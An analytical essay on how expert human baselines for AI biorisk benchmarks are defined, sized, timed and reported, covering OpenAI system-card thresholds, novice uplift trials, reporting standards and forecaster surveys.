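OpenAI compares its models with three human scores in its system cards. The median is the score of the person in the middle of the panel. The 80th percentile is the score that 80% of the panel did not exceed. OpenAI uses a consensus score on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people rarely write down. It takes the experts' most common answer to each question and marks those answers as if one person had given them.

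Voting helps because each expert knows the answers to only some questions. Suppose nine experts face a question with four options, two of them know the answer, and the other seven guess. An expert picked at random is right 42% of the time. The correct option wins the vote outright 55% of the time and ties for first another 22%, because the wrong guesses are split among the other three options.

The same effect appears in the real test, which has 60 questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gives the 80th-percentile expert's score as 63% and the consensus score as 80%. Most of the models it plotted scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%. A developer could therefore conclude that o3 beats "the expert baseline" or that it doesn't, depending on which score it chose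 as the baseline.

The consensus still disagreed with the answer key on 12 of the 60 questions. Most of the people who knew the answers to those 12 may not have taken part, or the key may be wrong.

The labels on these figures have also changed from one card to the next.

| OpenAI system card | Virology test | ProtocolQA, open-ended version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 40%, "average human baseline" | 54% consensus, 42% median |
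| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22.1%, median | 54%, consensus |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 22.1%, mean; 31%, 80th percentile | 54%, 80th percentile |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 22.1%, mean; 31%, 80th percentile | 54%, 80th percentile |

The 40% comes from a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single option, so it isn't comparable with the 22.1%. The other changes in the virology column matter little. SecureBio describes 22.1% as an average, which agrees with OpenAI's later label. The word "median" in the GPT-5.5 card looks like a mistake, but GPT-5.5 scored far above any plausible value of the average or the median.

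The change for ProtocolQA is more serious. In this version of the test, OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols and gave the questions to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. If 54% is a consensus score, it comes from pooled answers, and a model that scores below it might still beat nearly all of the 19 individually. If it is the 80th percentile, about four of them did at least that well on their own. The newer label, the 80th percentile, is perhaps more likely to be right, because it's hard to identify the most common answer when people write their own. OpenAI doesn't explain the change where it describes the test.

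### One model on both sides of the experts

How GPT-5.5 compared with experts in April 2026 depended on the baseline. OpenAI reported that it exceeded the "median" virologist and fell below the "consensus" on ProtocolQA. It also fell below the consensus on the tacit-knowledge test once OpenAI excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation per answer, passed the consensus on that test by one question. It answered 49 of 60 correctly (81.67%), and the experts' consensus got 48.

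GPT-5.5 scored above the expert baseline on the virology test but below the one on ProtocolQA. These results don't conflict, because the virology baseline represents a typical virologist, while the ProtocolQA baseline is considerably stronger than a typical laboratory scientist.

The pattern largely holds for later models. OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra because it trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology. The adjusted score counts every refusal as correct, so it is an upper bound on the score the model would get if it answered every question.

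| Test | Human threshold | People on the panel | Astra | Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 31%, 80th percentile | 36 | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54%, 80th percentile | 19 | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80%, consensus | – | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, 80th percentile | 12 | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On tacit knowledge, whether Astra passes the consensus depends on how refusals are counted. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions out of 60, so Astra apparently refused 16. SecureBio usually leaves out refused questions, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the consensus. The unadjusted 63.3% mostly reflects safety training, and human baseliners have no comparable reason to withhold an answer they know.

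ProtocolQA is the exception, since Astra stays below the threshold even with every refusal counted in its favor. OpenAI had reported 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. If the 42% median from 2025 still applies, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored at least ten of the 19 scientists, but it beat the median scientist by less than two questions. "Outperforms most PhD scientists" and "underperforms the expert threshold" would both accurately describe its result.

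Part of the reason may be that many bench scientists have carried out ProtocolQA's common procedures themselves, so each loses fewer points on questions outside their own specialty. But the models' scores have also hardly changed. In April 2025, a version of o3 with web access and no trained refusals had already passed the 42% median. When models stall on one test for well over a year while improving sharply elsewhere, faulty questions or an overly strict grader could be keeping their scores down.

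### A threshold that rests on one or two people

TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody had put online. OpenAI recruited 12 independent PhD experts to set the test's baseline. With 12 scores, the 80th percentile, 36.4%, lies between the third and fourth highest, so the threshold depends mostly on how two people did.

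Statisticians can estimate how far a panel's 80th percentile might be from the true one without knowing the shape of the score distribution. If OpenAI drew its 12 experts at random from a larger population, each had an 80% chance of scoring below that population's 80th percentile. The true value then lies between the panel's sixth-best score and its best score about 91% of the time, a range that covers half the panel. In 7% of such panels, all 12 experts score below the true 80th percentile.

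The 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA give a slightly better estimate of the 80th percentile. The range from the eighth-best score to the best covers the true value about 96% of the time, but it is still wide. Expressing the uncertainty in percentage points would require the individual scores. OpenAI could publish the 12 or 19 anonymous scores with very little effort, and readers could then check the median, the mean and the 80th percentile.

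The uncertainty might not change the verdict for Astra, because its unadjusted score of 48.4% is 12 points above the threshold and its adjusted score is 27 points above. The uncertainty would matter a good deal for a model that scored 38%, just above the threshold.

The models' scores also fluctuate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI suggests that the difference could be noise because the test is close to saturation. That is plausible with 156 questions. A drop of a point or two is about two questions, and the three questions written for each protocol probably don't give independent evidence.

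### Thresholds set by judgement

Three of these four thresholds are percentiles of a small panel and the fourth is the panel's vote, so unlike fixed pass marks, they would change if OpenAI recruited different people. For its most serious category of biological risk, helping experts develop new threats, OpenAI sets most thresholds without giving people the test.

One of these tests asked a model to predict which of several designed proteins would stick to a target. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level of concern, reasoning that errors compound across the steps of a project, so one unreliable step can make the whole project fail. By July, OpenAI had lowered the figure to 30% after a survey of 20 independent experts. Over the same months, it raised the threshold on a companion test of DNA design from beating a free design program 80% of the time to beating it 90% of the time.

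Neither change affected a decision, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far from all of these levels. OpenAI has since retired both tests and consulted 14 external experts for most of the replacements. It calls choosing those thresholds "difficult".

This approach is closer to what Glaser meant by a criterion, since it starts from what a model would have to do for the danger to change. It also removes the problem of a weak panel, because a baseliner's poor performance can't lower the threshold. But the threshold still comes from a small group of specialists, who now estimate what score would be high enough instead of answering the questions. Their first two estimates for the protein test were 20 percentage points apart.

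## How recruitment, time and effort change the expert being measured

A baseline depends on who sits the test, how long they have and how hard they try. Evaluators choose these conditions, often on a budget, and most ways of saving money probably lower the experts' score. The clearest case is Zhang and colleagues' February 2026 experiment on biological uplift, which compares experts with novices who had far more time and, in half of the experiment, AI.

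### Ten novices, with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices. The 47 with a background in science or engineering earned $50 an hour for coding and long design tasks. The other ten earned $28 an hour and answered the written questions over two months. Most of these ten had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, though one was working towards a computer science degree.

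These ten alternated between two conditions. In one they could search the web but had to avoid all AI, including Google's automatic summaries. In the other they could also use several leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the three tests below, they had up to 90 minutes per question, recorded a best guess every 30 minutes, and could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last guess. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and colleagues.

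| Test | Questions given to novices | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 40 | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Two novices attempted each question. If one had AI and the other didn't, each of the novices' virology scores is based on about 60 answers, and their lead over the experts is about three questions. Chance could easily produce that lead, but not the gap between 5.1% and 27.7%.

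### How much the extra time explains

The novices with AI may have outscored the experts because they could spend three to six times as long on a question. The best evidence against this is that the novices without AI also had 90 minutes, yet on the virology test they scored little better than someone tossing a coin for each statement. Zhang and colleagues report that these novices' scores stayed largely static as the time passed. Extra time and a search engine are evidently not enough for a novice to reach 27.7%.

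The virologists scored more than four times as high as the unaided novices in at most a third of the time, so their 22.2% reflects real expertise, even though it looks low.

Experts might still gain from another hour. Unlike a film graduate searching for an unfamiliar virus, a virologist can tell which results matter, and might use the hour to find a half-remembered paper or check the one statement they weren't sure of. The novices with AI improved over time on most tests, including the one on human pathogens, which suggests that time helps people who have a useful way to spend it. Experts are probably more like them in this respect than like the unaided novices.

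To match the people with AI on virology, the experts would have needed to correct one in 14 of their wrong answers. That seems quite achievable in an extra hour, especially since one wrong tick makes the whole answer wrong. On human pathogens they would have needed to correct one in seven, which is harder but still possible. On molecular biology the experts scored higher, even though the people with AI had at least three times as long.

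So the experiment is weak evidence that novices with AI would beat experts who had the same amount of time. The models' scores on their own are better evidence that a novice could do it. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% on the full virology test, so a novice who pasted each question into o3 and copied out the answer would probably have beaten the experts within minutes. The novices in the experiment mostly did worse than the models alone. On MBCT, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the score of the novices with AI help.

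The experts' short time limit remains a problem for claims about models too. The 22.2% is almost certainly the same baseline that SecureBio reports as 22.1%, so the virologists whom o3 outperformed had the same limit. To match o3, though, they would have had to correctly answer more than a quarter of the questions they failed. More time might well close a gap of five points, but closing this gap of 22 points would take much more than that.

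### Who ends up on the panel

Stricter entry requirements raise the experts' score if the required credential matches the work in the questions. In CyberMetric, the security quiz, volunteers with more than ten years of experience averaged 86%, against 70% for those with one to five years. Strict requirements in the wrong subject add little. The GPQA outsiders, for example, had doctorates in other sciences and scored 34%. Requirements also vary widely between evaluators. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the people who wrote its science test as experts, and 54.5% of them held doctorates, 34.3% master's degrees and 11.2% bachelor's degrees.

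The effect of the recruiting channel is harder to predict. McCaslin and colleagues warn of bias when all the experts come from a single research group. Its members will score higher than the field as a whole if they use the same methods as the people who wrote the answer key, and lower if they use different ones.

The recruitment channel matters for novices as well. Most of those who took the written tests for Zhang and colleagues were in-person staff, and some participants in the study had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them. They were probably better at using AI than most people with no lab experience, which would raise the scores of novices with AI but not of those without it.

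People who decline an invitation affect the baseline too. The specialists with the most current experience tend to have the least spare time, and if they decline, the average score falls. But senior professors may not have run an experiment themselves for years, so a panel might do better on questions about bench work if the professors decline and the postdocs take part. Readers can't tell whether refusals raised or lowered the baseline without knowing who refused. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose anything about recruitment that is likely to have biased the sample, but a developer could satisfy that request without reporting how many people declined.

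### Pay, tools and fatigue

McCaslin and colleagues count strong incentives, such as rewards for high scores, among the ways to get a person's best performance. They base this on earlier work on human baselines and do not measure the effect themselves. People plausibly try harder for more money, but the form of payment also matters. A flat fee per question rewards speed, while an hourly rate gives no reason to hurry and little reason to persist. A bonus for each correct answer can encourage people to rush past the hard questions, as some of AISI's baseliners did.

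Bonuses can also fail to motivate anyone if the scores they require are too high. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which experts earn $200 an hour, plus $50 for a score above 60%, $100 above 70% or $200 above 80%. On a test where specialists average 22%, hardly anyone could expect to earn even the $50 bonus. A bonus for finishing in the top third of the panel would suit such a test better.

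Most of the people taking Zhang and colleagues' written tests received no reward for high scores. This had the advantage of giving them little to gain by secretly using AI, but it also gave them little reason to persevere with a hopeless question for 90 minutes. The unaided novices' 5.1% may therefore be somewhat lower than determined novices would manage, and the unaided novices' scores may not have risen over time partly because they had given up.

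Letting experts consult colleagues would almost certainly raise their scores. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, the experts' pooled answers scored 80%, compared with 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile. Working virologists ask the person at the next bench all the time, so a baseline that forbids it measures something narrower than how well a laboratory solves its problems. (The ban on AI is easier to defend, because the purpose is to compare the model with what people can do without it.)

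Web access usually helps, but sometimes for the wrong reason. A few novices found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early. Having the right document can also matter a great deal. On one long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key paper at the start. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was the only one of the eight task sets where AI didn't help, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason is that participants only had to read the paper, not search for it. An expert who already knows which paper to open has a similar advantage, but still needs time to read it.

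Fatigue presumably lowers scores, though none of these baselines includes a measure of it. At 30 minutes each, ten hard questions take five hours. Evaluators could check for fatigue with almost no extra work by shuffling the questions and comparing people's accuracy early and late in the session. Practice might obscure the effect of fatigue, however. The ten novices each attempted about 40 tasks over two months, which is enough to get better at multi-select questions as well as tired of them.

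### Matching experts more closely

Two newer tests, neither about hazardous knowledge, show what happens when evaluators put more effort into the expert baseline. SciPredict, from April 2026, has 405 questions about the results of real experiments in 33 subfields of physics, biology and chemistry. The experiments all come from papers published after March 2025, so the tested models were unlikely to have seen the results. Sehwag and colleagues recruited a separate group of experts for the baseline and matched them to the questions by field and subfield.

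The matched experts still scored only about 20%, while the models scored between 14% and 26%. The experts averaged 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. Matching therefore doesn't guarantee a high score. The main reason here is probably that many results can't be predicted from a description of the experiment.

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. An expert can therefore be far more useful than a model with the same average accuracy, because the expert knows which of their own predictions to trust.

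The novices in the uplift experiment were much worse judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 35% without AI and 45% with it. Confidence ratings from the virologists would help readers interpret their 22% score. A virologist who is nearly always right about a fifth of the questions and openly unsure of the rest is a different kind of expert from one who is confidently wrong about most questions, but both would get the same percentile.

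### Giving experts time to prepare

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how well a person or model designs AI research experiments and interprets the results. It has eight tasks, and a separate AI agent does the programming for both people and models so that coding skill doesn't affect the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, many from leading laboratories and universities.

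Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review of it, knowing only the general topic. Like the models, each expert then had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, to be used within 120 hours. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Using the best expert attempt as the baseline raises it by a predictable amount. If *n* experts are chosen at random from a larger group, the best falls on average at the 100 × *n* / (*n* + 1) percentile of that group. TasteVal had an average of three experts per task, so its best-attempt baseline represents roughly the 75th percentile of similar researchers. The models' results are averages over six runs per task, which biases the comparison toward the experts. AISI's comparison of its best model with the average biologist had the opposite bias.

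The long time budget also let experts use skills that a 20-minute question can't reveal. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat this baseline. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the model to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model's lead could be small. The result is still harder to dismiss than most claims that a model beats experts, because rushed or unsuitable experts are an unlikely explanation for it.

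Virology evaluators can't copy the best-attempt rule directly. In TasteVal the experts see a score for their work as they go, so a research team could actually pick its best result. On a multi-select test, if three virologists each had an independent 22% chance of answering correctly, at least one would be right 53% of the time, but only someone with the answer key would know which one. Paid preparation would be easier to adopt. An evaluator could tell a virologist which technique the questions concern and pay for a day of reading, without showing them any of the questions.

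### What a report should disclose

Readers can adjust for a weak expert panel only if they know it was weak. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, has two levels for most of its requirements.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number, field of expertise, education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them |
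| The scores | Summary figures such as the mean | Uncertainty, and why these figures were chosen |
| The conditions | Time allowed and permitted resources | Motivation, and time people actually spent on a typical question |

Developers must also report any sign that participants weren't trying or broke the rules. McCaslin and colleagues want all of this in the model report itself, even when an outside group ran the baseline. Much of their reasoning comes from Wei and colleagues, who published guidance and a checklist for human baselines in 2025. Citing that work, McCaslin and colleagues say that small samples are a frequent problem and that evaluators should ideally calculate how many people they need before recruiting.

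The time experts actually spent may be the most useful item in the table, because a 30-minute limit means little if most of them stopped after eight. Zhang and colleagues' description of how the experts worked includes the time limit and the permitted resources, which meets the minimum for conditions. It omits how long the experts took, what they earned and how many there were.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Across all the tests in the three reports, 16 of the 23 requirements were met at least once in part or in full, and only eight were met in full. Counting requirements met in part, the best-documented test in OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, the best in Anthropic's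 met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19.

All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers couldn't have followed it. The three reviewers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that the scoring took some judgement. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Google's original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of specialists.

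Their own chart shows how easily a borrowed baseline can mislead. As they note beneath it, the virologists' score came from the multi-select version of the test, while Gemini took an easier version with one correct option per question. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, and OpenAI put the average person at 40% and 22%. Comparing o3's score on the easier version with the human score on the harder one would nearly double its apparent lead, from 19 points to 37.

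STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the test itself, so a fully disclosed baseline can still be a poor one. A developer could get full credit for describing in detail a baseline of five graduate students who were tired when they took the test, but readers would then know what "expert" meant.

### The cost of better baselines

Evaluators can reasonably reply to most of these criticisms that specialists are scarce and expensive. In some niches only a few people may have done the relevant work, and those who helped write the test can't take it. The TasteVal baseline cost an average of $9,123 per attempt, with experts' time valued at $119 an hour, or about $219,000 for 24 attempts covering eight tasks. Nobody is likely to pay for a baseline like that on a test with 300 questions. SciPredict's questions alone took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

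The need for secrecy also makes it harder to add baseliners, because each one sees the questions and could leak them. A leak might help an attacker or let the answers end up in a future model's training data. Some questions may fall under export controls. McCaslin and colleagues accept cost, legal limits and safety as valid reasons for having no human baseline.

These are good reasons for a small panel, but they don't justify saying little about it. Reporting the number of experts, their pay and how long they spent reveals nothing dangerous and takes almost no effort. If a detail is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share it with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which can confirm it publicly.

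Evaluators could also measure the effect of time without rebuilding the whole baseline. They could ask experts for a best guess after 30 minutes, as Zhang and colleagues did with the novices, and then pay them to continue for another hour. The change from the first guess to the last would show how much the short limit had held the experts back. At TasteVal's hourly rate, 200 answers of 90 minutes each would cost about $36,000.

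## From outscoring experts to a claim about danger

Even a well-paid panel with plenty of time can only show how a model compares with people on a set of questions. Getting from there to a claim about danger takes several more steps. Developers seldom write out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The model outscores most experts on the test.
2. The test covers knowledge that dangerous work requires.
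3. The experts who took the test could do such work, or advise someone else on it.
4. So the model can give help as good as an expert's.
5. So the developer should treat the model as having reached a danger level in its safety policy.

There is now strong evidence that leading models outscore experts. SecureBio found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert's score on its static question sets. Breadth may explain this lead, because the model is compared with one specialist at a time. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a comparison, run with SecureBio, in which o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A team can pool its specialties, so breadth explains less of this result, although five teams is a small sample.

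### What the questions leave out

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI links its tests to dangerous work by hypothesizing that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. A would-be attacker would also need materials, equipment, money and a way to avoid getting caught. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* therefore breaks bioterrorism into stages and uses a model with six parameters to estimate how AI might change the risk to society. Help with one stage raises the risk only to the extent that this stage was stopping people.

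A test arguably doesn't need to cover every obstacle an attacker faces if it covers the scarcest thing the attacker needs. AI Frontiers relies on roughly this reasoning when it warns that chatbots could pass virologists' scarce skills on to amateurs.

It is hard to judge which skill is scarcest without an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial on the subject so far. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow human cells, although people had expected novices to struggle because scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. These novices had far more trouble assembling DNA, much of which involves choosing the right pieces and reagents from a list.

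### Whether the experts could do the work

Virologists who average 22% on questions about their own specialties still grow viruses as part of their work, which weakens the argument that a model is dangerous because it outscores them. If the test measures what people need to know in the lab, most virologists lack most of it, and outscoring them is no great achievement. If virologists are much more capable than their scores suggest, the test doesn't measure much of their ability, and a model could outscore them without having that ability.

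A fair defense of the tests is that diagnosing a fault from a written description may be a real part of laboratory skill, and that experts may be mediocre at it because they normally repeat the experiment or ask a colleague. A model that does this better could still be useful to them and to others. But this defense supports only the claim that the model is better than virologists at one part of their work, not that it is as good as a virologist overall.

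Advising a beginner is a different skill again. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial before publication. The group consisted of 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The virologists overestimated the novices most. With groups this small, the differences could be due to chance, but the virologists clearly couldn't predict from their knowledge of the work how a beginner would fare.

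### Seventy-seven novices with o3

Hong and colleagues came close to directly testing whether a high-scoring model gives people useful help. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

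The researchers picked these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA, and the models ran without the usual safety filters. Participants had goals, equipment and an inventory that included irrelevant supplies, but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind widely used in gene therapy.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks, and so did five people without it.

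| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |

So few people finished that the main result is compatible with anything from a large disadvantage to a large benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with this few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

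Other measures lean towards a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% completed the cell task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Using a statistical model they had not planned in advance, they then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A benefit is more likely than not, but the interval also includes a moderate reduction in the chance of success.

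The trial casts serious doubt on the claim that a model that outscores 94% of virologists is equivalent to having a virologist on call. It doesn't quite refute the claim, because no group in the trial had a virologist to call. If novices with a virologist on call had also succeeded 6% of the time, the model could be as good as a virologist and still make little difference. Adding a third group with that support would show how much of the failure came from the model's advice and how much from the novices' lack of hands-on experience.

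Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Four in ten people with AI never uploaded a picture to it, although many virology questions include one. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to novices, because experts write the questions. A specialist's question contains the right technical terms and the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention and may not notice a wrong answer. If they are right, a novice could fail to get knowledge from a model that has it.

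But the models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the assembly task. As a result, although participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the correct ones. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. These models had outscored experts on tests, and their bad advice on ordinary laboratory work suggests that the tests missed some knowledge that can be written down, as well as hands-on skill.

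### Better plans on paper

AISI found a much larger effect when it asked for a plan instead of a finished product. In its trends report, non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible experimental protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a success rate of 10% to 34%, or a rate of 50% to 82%, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeed. AISI doesn't give the underlying rates with this result. If AI had improved the odds by as much in Hong and colleagues' trial, about 19 of the 77 people would have completed the core tasks, instead of four.

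The two findings are compatible. Writing a protocol is close to what models do on tests, and a person can copy much of it from the screen, but carrying one out takes weeks, and many small errors can spoil it. AISI scored protocols on a 10-point rubric, where a score below five means an essential component is missing, and verified selected protocols in a laboratory. The laboratory checks make the rubric more credible, but they don't show that the novices who wrote the protocols could have carried them out.

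AISI also reports internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues saw no clear relation between model use and success on the cell task. Heavier users in AISI's studies may have been more determined, and determined people probably do better in a laboratory anyway. Until AISI publishes these studies in detail, the randomised trial deserves more weight as evidence about laboratory performance.

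The study by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence about today's models, which are much stronger, and they say their results may be unsuitable as an estimate of the worst case. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more recent written exercise in virology. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their plans, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, at 57.4% against 48.3%, so the better test score went with better help. But participants using Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures, which suggests the relation is loose. Nobody produced a complete protocol with any of the three models.

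### What forecasters thought a test result would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify how much AI test performance adds to the danger. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

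Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The comparison with the five teams showed that o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The survey doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%. An expert who imagines a model reaching this level years earlier than expected may also imagine that AI has advanced quickly in other ways, and may be forecasting the combined effect. The same experts gave a median risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. They apparently found a high score on a troubleshooting test at least as worrying as the ability the test is supposed to warn about. It would be odd for a sign of that ability to be as dangerous as the ability itself, though the two medians come from separate questions and the gap is small.

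Later forecasts point the same way. Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 people after o3 had matched the best team, and the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3% again. This was a different group, and its definition of an outbreak was broader, since it also counted $1 trillion in damage. If forecasters had taken the virology result as seriously as the first survey implied, one would expect a higher figure. (Perhaps some of them hadn't heard about it.)

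Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They would react more strongly to a clear success, with the median rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks and only 5% of those without it did.

These estimates are opinions about an event that has few precedents, and nobody can check whether 0.2% is more accurate than 0.3%. They are mainly useful for showing what informed people treat as evidence. The first group changed its estimates a lot in response to a hypothetical test score, while the second group changed its estimates only slightly after a real laboratory result.

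The first survey also suggests that the response to a high score matters as much as the score. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and guarded against attempts to bypass safeguards, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

### Is breadth the danger, or are the experts a weak yardstick?

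People who find the baselines alarming can accept nearly every criticism of them and still be alarmed. Even if the virologists had too little time, the scoring was harsh and the model outscored them partly because of the breadth of its training data, an attacker can still get broader advice from it than from any single specialist, at any hour and without having to explain why.

Trained scientists may benefit most from a model's broad knowledge, because they may only need help with a method close to their own, while a novice has to learn everything. In the earlier example of ten experts, the model that scored 45% everywhere would help each expert little in their own niche but considerably outside it.

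In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported the company's statement that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Researchers disagree about what the AI contributed. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who had seen no example among Anthropic's cases that would have been impossible without AI, but who added that AI does make the protocols accessible to more people. Wain-Hobson thinks that academics played the cases down, and points out that the users had tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards.

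Critics of the expert baseline can accept that breadth is valuable and still object to inferring danger from a model's higher score. The experts' average of 22% is a low standard for advice that somebody would rely on for months of work. A model that scores much higher, say 58%, still gets more than four questions in ten wrong, and a novice usually can't tell which ones. Hong and colleagues' participants had such a source of advice for eight weeks, and it helped them rather little.

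The danger from a partly reliable model depends on who uses it. A broad model helps people who can recognize its bad answers, even if it is often wrong, but others may lose a week to each mistake. Existing policies mostly use troubleshooting tests to judge the danger from novices, yet the argument that a model's breadth makes it dangerous is stronger for people with some training.

This fits SecureBio's conclusion on GPT-5.5, where its main remaining concern was that the model could help expert actors with sophisticated planning. OpenAI's card for the model also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether it could help biology experts in hypothetical national-security scenarios. OpenAI reports that the centre found no broad increase in such capabilities over a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. A model can therefore outscore every expert on static tests without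 a matching increase in how much it helps them. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe, because GPT-5 may already have helped experts considerably.

### What developers now do with expert scores

OpenAI calls its expert scores "indicative thresholds" and uses them to help judge whether a model has reached the level it calls High. A model at this level can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, counting refusals as correct answers. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, but added that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It also thinks models may have outgrown two of the four tests and is considering retiring them.

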